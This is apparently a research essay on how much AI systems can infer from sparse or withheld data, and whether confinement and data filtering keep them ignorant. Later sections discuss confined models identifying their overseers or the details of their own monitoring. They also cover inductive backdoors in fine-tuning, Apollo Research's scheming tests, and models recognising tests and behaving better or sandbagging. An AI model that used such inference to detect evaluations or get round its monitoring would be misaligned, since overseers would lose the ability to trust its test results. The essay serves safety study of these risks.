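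This defence works, but it makes the claim hard to assess. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives, so a computable version of general relativity is under consideration, in the weakest sense, whatever the frames show. The claim is interesting only if the frames make the theory rank near the top by weight. If the theory takes 50 more bits to specify than a rival that fits the frames equally well, its weight is about a quadrillion times smaller.

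The dispute then depends on how simple general relativity is. A second commenter argued that it might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler. The commenter said its central equation fits on one line and seems difficult mainly to people who find flat space natural and have to learn about curved space. In response, titotal said that Newton's theory needs fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration. The commenter replied that a theory's simplicity is separate from the effort of computing its predictions.

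Solomonoff induction does ignore running time, which supports the commenter. But its hypotheses are programs that have to print the data, so it counts the length of any code needed to turn an equation into predictions, and this favours titotal. In the end titotal granted that general relativity might be the simpler theory for somebody who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light has a constant speed. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

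Another commenter thought that the length of the laws hardly matters. A program that prints the video also has to specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. These bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels, would take up far more of the program than the laws. An ideal reasoner might even prefer more complicated laws if they came with simpler bridge rules. Someone else replied that the bridge rules might fit into a few megabytes, about as much data as a few images contain.

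Three uncompressed frames of a falling apple from a basic webcam, at 640 × 480 pixels and three bytes per pixel, come to about 2.8 megabytes. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and most of the remaining data describes that particular apple and its background. Several commenters hoped to learn more from the light than from the fall, using shadows, refraction in water droplets, and the spectrum. As titotal pointed out, a webcam records only three colour values for each pixel, not a spectrum.

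The objections show that three frames could not make general relativity probable for a mind with no other data. The theory might still rank high enough to be considered, because nobody in the discussion worked out how long the competing programs would be. One participant said this could be done by estimating the complexity of the major theories and the amount of incompressible data in the video, but that it would take too much effort.

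### What the reasoner already knows

The apple's observer has enormous intelligence but no experience. Even titotal says that a real system would never be so constrained. A language model has learned from a large share of everything people have written, including physics textbooks. If it recognises the apple, it doesn't need to infer general relativity, because its training data already covered the theory.

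Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add prior knowledge to Solomonoff induction. One is to measure the length of each program for a computer that already has the knowledge as an input. The other is to put the knowledge at the front of the data, as if the reasoner had observed it earlier. In theory the two are nearly equivalent. Extra knowledge never makes the shortest description of the truth longer, since a program can ignore it, and it often makes the description much shorter.

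In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) proved a bound on a reasoner's future errors that depends on how complex the truth is given what the reasoner has already seen. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with an image that takes about a million bits to describe and is sent repeatedly. Before the first copy arrives, the bound allows errors on the order of a million. After one copy, the reasoner needs only the rule "repeat", and the bound on its future errors is very small.

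Suppose the hidden fact is which company runs the computer that a system is on. A mind with no data would have to discover that people exist, that they form companies, and that some companies build AI systems. A trained model might start with a list of twelve plausible companies. If they are equally likely, it needs only log₂(12), or about 3.6, bits of information to identify the right one. Similarly, a model that can narrow the author of an unsigned letter down to a thousand people needs about 10 more bits to identify the author, instead of the 33 needed to pick one person out of everyone alive.

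What a reasoner can infer from data also depends on what it already knows. The word "half-term" in a letter suggests that the writer lives in Britain, but only to a reader who knows where people use the word. A model that has read millions of letters can get several bits of information from a phrase that would be useless to the apple's observer.

Trained models are only approximations of an ideal reasoner, and the quality of the approximation can vary greatly from one subject to another. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, treat the training of a language model as an attempt to copy an ideal predictor that has a prior weight for each kind of data source, which they call an environment. In an environment with prior weight w, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about log₂(1/w). For a model whose average loss in training is within η bits of the ideal, the bound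 grows to about

log₂(1/w) + η/w

The second term can be much larger than the first. If w is one in a million and η is 0.01, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000, leaving out constant factors. Li and Teng prove that an error of this size is unavoidable in the worst case. They take an ideal predictor and corrupt its predictions only after an opening that is very rare in training. This barely changes its average loss, but the altered predictor makes errors every time in an environment that always begins with that opening. However, the extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments in proportion to their weights.

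The theorem shows how an approximate predictor can fail, but not that any existing model fails this way. Still, it gives a reason to expect inference skill to be uneven. Language models encounter letters, companies and people's habits far more often than invented files with unfamiliar rules. A model could therefore do badly on such a file and still need very little evidence to identify the people overseeing it. However much the model had read, it would still need about 56 bits of evidence to identify a random password of twelve lower-case letters.

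## What happened when people and AI systems were given unexplained data or rules?

In June 2022, members of an internet forum tried to decode an unexplained binary file. The contest arose from a dispute about *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's story in which humanity works out the physics of another universe from a few pictures. Members disagreed about whether anyone could decode a file without knowing where it came from.

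One of them thought this was often impossible, because a file's structure may not determine its meaning. Suppose a space telescope measures the pressure once a second for two weeks, always gets zero, and stores each reading as one byte. The file consists of 1,209,600 zero bytes. But two sensors that took 604,800 readings each would produce the same file, and so would one sensor whose 302,400 readings took up four bytes each. Nobody could tell from the zeros which of these setups produced the file, or whether the readings were in kilopascals or pounds per square inch.

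Others replied that pictures are easier. Neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, so someone who doesn't know a picture's width can try every width and keep the one that makes adjacent pixels most similar. The sceptic answered that the number of possible formats grows too quickly for this. If each pixel uses 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels and 595,665 among five. Another member thought a decoder could ignore most of these formats because they are so unlikely.

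Another member then made a file for the forum to decode and offered the contest as "some experimental evidence". Solomonoff induction would easily solve such a puzzle, but it was unclear how well reasoners with limited computing power would do.

### The contest

The file held 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or about 17 kilobytes. According to the backstory, a friend at NASA had sent it without explanation. The solvers could work together and had two weeks to describe the process that generated it, ideally with a short program, but they needed two days.

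Participants first tried to work out the encoding. Every eighth byte took one of only four values, which suggested that the file was made up of eight-byte blocks. One participant read each block as a double-precision floating-point number, the format in which most computers store decimals. The first few blocks came out as 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. Random bytes would almost never produce numbers with so few decimal places.

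Other participants looked for relations between the numbers. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and many came in pairs of x and −x. One plot suggested that each number depended on numbers about 73 percent as far into the file. The winner used these observations and experiments with the opening numbers to find the rule.

The rule builds a list that starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step, the program takes the next two unused numbers, a and b. If both are smaller than 2, ignoring minus signs, it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds a/2 and moves on one place.

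| a and b | Both smaller than 2? | Numbers added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 2.1 | No | 1.3/2 = 0.65 |
| 2.1 and −0.5 | No | 2.1/2 = 1.05 |
| −0.5 and 0.65 | Yes | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05 and 0.675 | Yes | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |

The organiser ran 1,000 of these steps. The list grows faster than the program uses it up, and by the end the program had used 1,546 of the 2,095 numbers, or 74 percent. This explains the pattern in the plot.

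The winner's program has fewer than twenty lines and reproduces the file exactly. An ordinary zip program only shrank the file to 59 percent of its size, because it could exploit repeated bytes but could not find the rule.

The sceptic was not persuaded, and complained that the file used a standard encoding, which the original argument had excluded. The organiser also regretted using one, partly because the alien backstory may then have made the puzzle harder. Some solvers seem to have rejected the correct format because aliens would be unlikely to use it.

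A more serious objection is that the file showed the whole process. Every number after the first three came from one or two others in the file, so the solvers had all the numbers they needed to look for the relations between them. Measurements of the real world usually record a small part of a much larger system. The solvers also knew that a short program existed, and there were many of them, posting nearly a hundred comments in total. The organiser judged the challenge a little too easy but still counted the result as evidence for the power of intelligence. That seems fair for problems where the rule is strange but the format is familiar and the data is complete.

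### Harder files

A follow-up contest, *Challenge*, asked for a short program that generates a second file. The hidden program was about as long and complex as the solution to the first puzzle, and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists. But it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, so solvers could test few guesses unless they rewrote each one in a faster language. *Challenge* says, "I'd be shocked if anyone solved this one," and was meant partly to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs.

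Nobody had posted a solution in the discussion by May 2024, and there seems to be no public report of one since, from a person or an AI model. This is only weak evidence that people can't solve the puzzle, because many solvers had just used up their enthusiasm on the first contest. The programs that produced the two files were similar in length, but a forum explained the first file in two days and apparently never explained the second, so difficulty depends on more than program length. The second file would be a good test for a current model because there is no published answer it could have memorized.

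The sceptic also made a file that was supposed to contain the output of an alien camera. To make it, the sceptic converted a photograph of a bismuth crystal into 24-bit sensor readings, rearranged the colours, added noise, and inserted extra bits like those computers use to catch transmission errors. People still found the picture. One way of viewing the file showed a recognisable image even though it used the wrong number of bits per byte and skipped most of the data. The sceptic had expected solvers to work out the transmission format first, and admitted that the hard part was over once they could see what the picture was.

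This file also tested a prediction by the sceptic's opponent that the best compression programs would contain something like a model of the photographed scene. The best general-purpose method, applied after people had worked out how the data were arranged, reduced the file to 713,248 bytes. The best method written specially for the file reduced it to 712,439 bytes without the headers, about 0.1 percent smaller. Neither contained a description of the crystal. Most of what remained was noise and fine detail, which no understanding of crystals would help to compress, so the solvers' compression scores did not reflect their knowledge that they were looking at bismuth.

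A commenter on *Challenge* advised future puzzle-makers to put a recognisable regularity in every layer of a message, so that solvers can tell when they have decoded a layer correctly. A sender who wants to be understood would do the same. Heller (2018), in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*, tested how the public would cope with a pretend message from such a sender. But nobody arranges leaked data so that a confined AI system can understand them. The system may not need that help, since most such data would be text or code in formats it already knows.

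People can sometimes interpret data without a helpful sender. A puzzle in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, consisted only of the contents of a real machine's permanent memory. The puzzle's creator avoided any processor that people had read about, but a group still solved it in five days.

### Does predicting orbits require Newton's laws?

The forum's solvers had to state a rule. Many tests of AI systems require only predictions, and a system might predict well without finding the rule.

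In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model was small by current standards, with 109 million parameters, and its only task was to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position, even in solar systems it had not seen.

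Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's theory, the researchers briefly trained it on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances correctly should have needed few examples.

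When the researchers gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. A much simpler method, which had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, led to the correct law every time.

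Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the errors frequently left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict a legal next move.

The researchers also tried three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The researchers did not tell the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

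These models had certainly encountered Newton's law in their training data. If they had guessed that the numbers fell with the square of the distance from the sun, they could have calculated all the rest from a single example. So they failed to recognise a familiar law, which is different from failing to discover an unfamiliar one. They also had to write out 450 predictions in one answer, which is a poor way to elicit an ability. All three models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

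Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own arbitrary symbol. The network therefore started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and by the end it had learned the layout of space only roughly. Because it couldn't measure distance accurately, it had little chance of working out a force that depends on distance.

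Liu and colleagues supplied the positions as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. The theory it learned then depended on how many past positions it received. The researchers scored how accurately they could read quantities from its internal activity, with 1 being perfect. When the network received the last 100 positions, the score was about 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. When it received only the last two, the score for the force rose to 0.999 and the score for the shape fell to about 0.9.

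The network with the longer memory had learned Kepler's ellipses, and it predicted orbits more accurately than the network that represented Newton's force. A tester who ranked the two by their predictions would therefore have put the Newton network second.

This result does not quite show that a network discovered Newton's laws. Under those laws, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one, so the researchers gave the network part of the answer by limiting it to two positions. They also knew which quantity to look for. And even if researchers can read a force from a network's internal activity, the network may not use that force on a new task. Vafa and colleagues had tested for such use.

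### Physics with altered laws

A tester can stop a language model from answering from memory by changing the laws of physics in a simulation. *NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built on this idea. In one example, described in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses the inputs for simulated experiments, sees the results, and submits a formula for the hidden law.

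There are 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. Each set of 27 covers every combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law, and three levels of complexity for the system around it. In the simplest setting, the model can measure the hidden law directly. In the others, the law is one part of a system whose other equations the model knows.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the test appeared, had the best result. It recovered 75.9 percent of the laws overall but only 40.3 percent of those in complex systems, according to Papernotes' summary of *NewtonBench*. According to the same summary, the stronger models did worse when they could run code. Testing them only with code would therefore have underestimated their ability.

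A model can't recite a law that has been altered, but it can still use much of what it knows. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the altered laws keep the units consistent, which rules out many formulas. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench also tells the model which variables matter. Suppose a model knows that the force depends on two masses and a distance, and guesses that the tester has changed only the power of the distance. If 16 powers are plausible, it needs four bits of information to identify the right one. Doubling the distance once is enough, because each power makes the force fall by a different factor, such as 4 under Newton's law and about 2.8 if the power is 1.5. A reasoner who had never heard of gravity would need far more information.

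The choice of experiments matters too. If a model tries only distances between 1 and 1.1 metres, it can adjust the constants so that both laws stay within about 2.4 percent of a curve midway between them, and a little measurement noise would hide the difference. Between 1 and 100 metres, their predictions diverge by a factor of ten. A model could therefore fail because it ran uninformative experiments, even if it would have recognised the law in better data.

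*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) separates these two skills. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps, investigates a simulated world whose particles obey a hidden force law. It has a fixed number of rounds to run experiments or propose laws, and then submits a written explanation and a program. A second version of the test is the same except that the agent does not choose the experiments, so any gap between its scores on the two versions comes from its choice of experiments.

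*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts models in simulated rooms and lets them explore. The first room has ordinary physics, with three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of the next 14 rooms changes one law. The ordinary room is a useful control because, without it, a model that reported a strange new law in every room would score well.

Newer studies also use different criteria for success. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the NewtonBench tasks without measurement noise and scores each answer in two ways. Another AI model judges whether the formula is equivalent to the true law, ignoring the values of constants, and a calculation measures how well the formula predicts 5,000 new results. As with Kepler's ellipses, a formula can predict well without having the right form.

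*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* adds real scientific data and asks models for laws that fit unseen observations better than the published formulas do. It concludes that current language models show some ability to discover laws but don't do so reliably. They often propose a good law but submit a worse one because they are poor at judging their own candidates. This could be easy to fix, since having a person or program pick the best candidate would raise the score without making the model any better at thinking of laws.

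### Old texts and old ciphers

Another way to rule out memory is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and then ask it to make the discovery. If a model trained only on writing from before 1905 were given the measurements that puzzled physicists at the time and arrived at special relativity, it could not have been repeating Einstein's theory from its training data.

Even so, the result would be hard to interpret. A wrongly dated book or a modern foreword could put the answer in the training data. Much less text survives from before 1905 than exists now, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Some of the work was also in print before 1905, including equations by Hendrik Lorentz that are part of Einstein's theory.

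The questions could also reveal too much, because whoever writes them already knows which measurements matter. Choosing the three relevant measurements from a list of 1,000 gives the model about 27 bits of information that the physicists of the time had to find for themselves. A fairer test would give the model all 1,000 and have it pick out the strange ones.

Unsolved ciphers avoid some of these problems, because no answer exists for a model to have read. Schneier (2026), in *claude fable solves a historical cipher*, discussed a report that an Anthropic model had deciphered one. Readers soon questioned the source. One quoted a claim that the cipher is missing from its expected place in the original 1653 book, and noted that the report seemed to rely on an 1834 edition. Another thought such successes come from searching and testing very quickly. If so, they may not carry over to problems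 where each guess is slow to test, like the second forum file.

### Games without stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar reasoning problems, released it in March 2026. People can solve every environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

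That changed within months. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 percent for the model of that name. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, published the same day.

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each situation, carries out its actions, and controls how much of its earlier experience it can still use. The foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, gave the lower score. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model retains over a long session. The large difference isn't surprising, because a player who loses track of earlier moves in a game without stated rules has to keep rediscovering what those moves did.

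The standard harness is better for comparing models, because a difference in score is then less likely to come from the software. The higher score is more relevant for a capability evaluation. A developer who used the 62.7 percent to argue that a model often fails to learn unfamiliar rules would be wrong about the same model in a different harness. In March, a developer could have based that argument on a score close to zero, but it would have been out of date by the summer for anyone using the newest models.

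These scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from better inference. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, or made the models better at keeping notes. A tester has to vary one thing at a time to separate these causes.

The first forum file would be a convenient starting point, but its published solution may now be in many models' training data, so a tester could invent a new rule of the same kind. The tester could give a model the resulting numbers as plain decimals, then as raw bytes, then in an encoding that nobody has used before. Separately, the tester could delete every second number, which would remove the sources of many of the remaining ones. Running each version with and without code would show how much the model's results depend on tools. This would produce the graded series that Voudouris asks for instead of a single pass rate. If a model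 found the rule from the decimals but not from the unfamiliar encoding, the tester would know that the encoding had stopped it.

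## Does withholding information keep an AI system ignorant of it?

Testers invented most of the hidden rules described so far, so they didn't have to worry about traces of those rules elsewhere. A developer who relies on a system's ignorance has a harder job, because most facts worth hiding are connected to other facts that the system knows. The developer can remove a subject from the training data, or avoid telling the finished system who its users are and where they live.

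### Clues scattered through training data

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could learn a fact that no document in its training data states. They used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In one task, they called Paris "City 50337" and gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 thousands of examples of its distance and direction from other cities. None of those cities was within 2,000 km of Paris.

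In principle, three distances are enough to locate the city. Each one places it on a circle around a known city, and three circles usually cross at a single point. But the model was trained on these examples one at a time, and the researchers included none of them in the prompt when they asked their questions. The model also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

The researchers did this with five cities, using about 5,000 examples for each, and repeated the training ten times. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models were right 56 percent of the time on average. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They were worse at estimating distances to nearby cities, even though anyone who knows that a city is Paris knows roughly how far it is from London.

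Another task used 19 arithmetic rules, such as "add 14" or "divide by 3 and round down", each with a random six-letter name. The model was given only individual pairs of inputs and outputs. Afterwards it could write most of the simple rules as computer code, even one as unusual as x + 883, but it struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. In a harder version, the researchers removed the names and mixed two rules together, and the models did poorly, though better than the baseline.

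The harder version is closer to real censorship, because clues to a censored fact would be unlabeled and scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability where it mattered for safety. Still, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Models have since become better at reasoning without writing anything down. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the tasks they can do this way, measured by how long a person would take, have doubled in length roughly every year since 2019 and now take minutes. That is only indirect evidence, since those tasks don't require a model to collect clues from its training data.

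Later experiments suggest a problem with filters that check documents one at a time. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and didn't identify him by itself, so such a filter would have let them all through, but the model still took on Hitler's persona. Models can also learn unstated facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which researchers trained models to choose risky options, and some then called themselves risky.

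In all these cases, the model had already learned the answer under another name. GPT-3.5 was trained on a great deal of text about Paris, and only had to infer that City 50337 was the same place. A fact the developer had removed from the training data altogether would be harder to reconstruct.

### Removing a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training data. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained two or more terms from a list, which amounted to 8 to 10 percent of the documents. They then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

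Ignorance was tricky to measure. On the original four-option test, always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, against 25 percent for guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

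The ignorance was also fairly hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the missing subject. When developers instead suppressed the knowledge after training, models resisted less than a tenth as much. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion that each model was trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't much in absolute terms.

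These results are consistent with *Connecting the Dots*, because a filter that deletes nearly a tenth of all documents removes many of the clues as well as the facts. A developer who deleted only the sentences that state a dangerous fact shouldn't expect the same result. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the remaining clues.

Broad filters discard a lot of good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98 percent of its targets, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This also catches unwanted fragments in otherwise harmless documents. These fragments can teach a model more than one might expect. They note that GPT-2, an early language model trained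 on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrase.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of a language model's training data and tried to preserve biology, using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

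The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. This is somewhat reassuring if the worry is that larger models will fill in what is missing, but the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, just more slowly than the unfiltered ones. These experiments don't show whether a model hundreds of times larger would stay ignorant.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With both methods, a billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone.

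Adding false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues mixed inaccurate biology documents into the training data, and the models' scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test. False documents may also fail because models can learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that a model absorbs less from a source that the rest of its training data contradicts.

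Even a perfect filter affects only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues showed their filtered models the summary of a biology paper, the models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the internet could find such a paper itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find it too, so the model might add little danger. This is a fair answer to concerns about misuse, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the system itself from knowing something.

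O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. If so, a developer could fairly easily remove the details of its own monitoring software, but would have much more trouble removing the general idea that companies monitor their AI systems, which a model could pick up from news stories, novels and discussions of office computers.

### Removing everything after a date

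Models trained only on old texts are also a convenient way to test whether withholding works, since they should contain no information about later events. Talkie, for example, is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several of these models on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, measuring how surprising each description is to each model. Surprise starts to rise around the cutoff date, but not exactly at it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese, calls the change "a ramp, not a step". The ramp begins before 1840 because most of the model's text from the period comes from court chronicles that end in 1820. The stated cutoff is therefore only a rough guide to what information a model has.

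Telling a current model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff is much less reliable. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model asked about an old company's prospects may avoid mentioning its later bankruptcy but still sound oddly pessimistic.

### Identifying people from what they write

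Developers also try to remove private information about people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing sensitive personal details from all of a model's pretraining data. But this doesn't prevent the finished model from working out new details from what a user writes.

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. Later, Du and colleagues reported 85 to 92 percent accuracy in extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous posts. Knowing that somebody is a nurse in Leeds is not enough to identify her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also work out who a person is.

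The researchers needed cases where they already knew the answer, so they found people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then tested whether a system could match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000. The system could decline to answer. When set to answer only if it was very confident, it correctly matched 45 percent of the profiles, and 99 percent of its answers were right. That is about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. An older method that didn't use a language model correctly matched 0.1 percent at the same level of accuracy.

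Adding candidates made the task only a little harder. With the system set so that 90 percent of its answers were right, it found 68 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000, although picking out an account from the larger pool takes about 6.5 more bits of information.

The amount of text made a bigger difference. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, containing only opinions about films. The system matched 8.5 percent of the profiles, again with 90 percent of its answers right. It matched about 3 percent of people whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48 percent of those with ten or more.

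Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name are probably less careful about anonymity than most. They also tested their system on 33 interviews with scientists, which the publisher had partly redacted to protect the scientists' privacy. The system, which could search the internet, named 9 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the numbers are uncertain.

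In the matching tests above, the right answer was always among the candidates. A system that has to guess who is talking to it may not have that guarantee. Using a third set of Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a system could find 9 percent of the matches with 90 percent of its answers right.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. It requires the system to wrongly name someone for only about one in a million people without a match, but the test included only 5,000 such people. The system must have made no wrong guesses about them, but that would happen more than a third of the time even if its true rate of wrong guesses were one in 5,000. In that case, about 96 percent of the names it gave would be wrong.

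These systems also had either a set of candidate profiles or access to the internet. A confined system would have neither and would have to rely on what it retained about people from its training. Confinement probably protects most private individuals, but it protects a well-known AI researcher much less, because the training data may include hundreds of pages by and about her.

Writing style can also identify an author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that a system combining measurements of style with a language model's reasoning was highly accurate at identifying who wrote news articles. It also reports that rewriting an article could make its author harder to identify while preserving its meaning. A developer could similarly rewrite its employees' messages before a confined system reads them. But rewriting preserves the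 content, and Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on content rather than style.

### Inference or a stock of cues?

Sherlock Holmes needs both skilled reasoning and knowledge of what leaves marks on boots and sleeves to draw conclusions about a stranger from them. *Sherlockian Abduction*, an online discussion group, is trying to compile a master list of such revealing details, and it asks for counterexamples, meaning other possible causes of the same detail. Someone with a long enough list could identify many strangers' jobs without being especially clever.

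A language model's training data contains a very large number of facts. When the model places a photograph in Brazil and cites the road signs, it may have combined several weak clues, recognised one decisive detail, or been trained on the same photograph with a caption. If the developer only wanted to hide that the photograph came from Brazil, it has failed in all three cases.

The difference matters when someone uses the result to predict what else the model could infer. A model that recognises Brazilian road signs may be unable to work out where a photograph of an unfamiliar kind of building was taken. Similarly, a model might recognise a famous researcher's prose but be unable to identify which of two unknown employees wrote a message.

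Some evidence suggests that models do more than remember. Lermen and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning raised the share of forum accounts identified from 36 to 45 percent when 99 percent of answers had to be right, but made almost no difference when 90 percent was enough. They take the improvement as a sign that memory can't explain all of the models' success. This is reasonable, although extra reasoning could also help a model search its memory. They also suspect that most models have seen Hacker News and Reddit in training but not LinkedIn profiles, so a model would be unlikely to have memorised which accounts match which profiles.

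However, Lermen and colleagues describe a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which models often identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. This suggests that familiarity with the people or the text helps a lot. The arithmetic task in *Connecting the Dots* is better evidence of inference, because a random six-letter name can't be a familiar cue for "add 883", though even there the model already understood addition.

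A tester could separate the two abilities by inventing a country, with its own holidays, slang and school system, and describing it to the model. The model would have to work out from unsigned letters which town each writer lived in. It could not have memorised the cues, and the tester could control how many it had to combine. If the model did as well with these letters as with letters from Britain, its success with British letters would be more likely to carry over to other new facts.

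A model that did badly on a test of reasoning about hidden facts might still identify its users easily, because real users leave familiar cues. The developer would also have to repeat its tests of ignorance whenever it trained a model on newer text. If a company's employees start writing publicly about their work, the next model may recognise the company from a phrase that the previous model did not connect with it, even if the developer has removed every document that mentions the model.

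## Can an AI system infer that it is being tested, and does that spoil the test?

Researchers publish their tests of AI systems, so later models can learn from their training data what a test looks like. A model can also notice flaws in a test it has never seen. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and some scenarios in its paper *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* included a file that was supposed to contain another AI model. Most leading models checked the file's size, which was originally so small that they concluded the scenario was implausible. Models sometimes also checked the date and realised that it made no sense, so Apollo Research had to start generating a believable date for each scenario.

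These models had inferred a hidden fact about their own situation. A model that recognises a test might behave better than in ordinary use, or score below its ability. How much this matters depends on how often models recognise tests and how they respond.

### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct way to check whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. In 2024, Laine and colleagues included a task like this in a large set of tests of situational awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine models a separate set of 1,000 transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from ordinary use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

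*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 12 newer models, using 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

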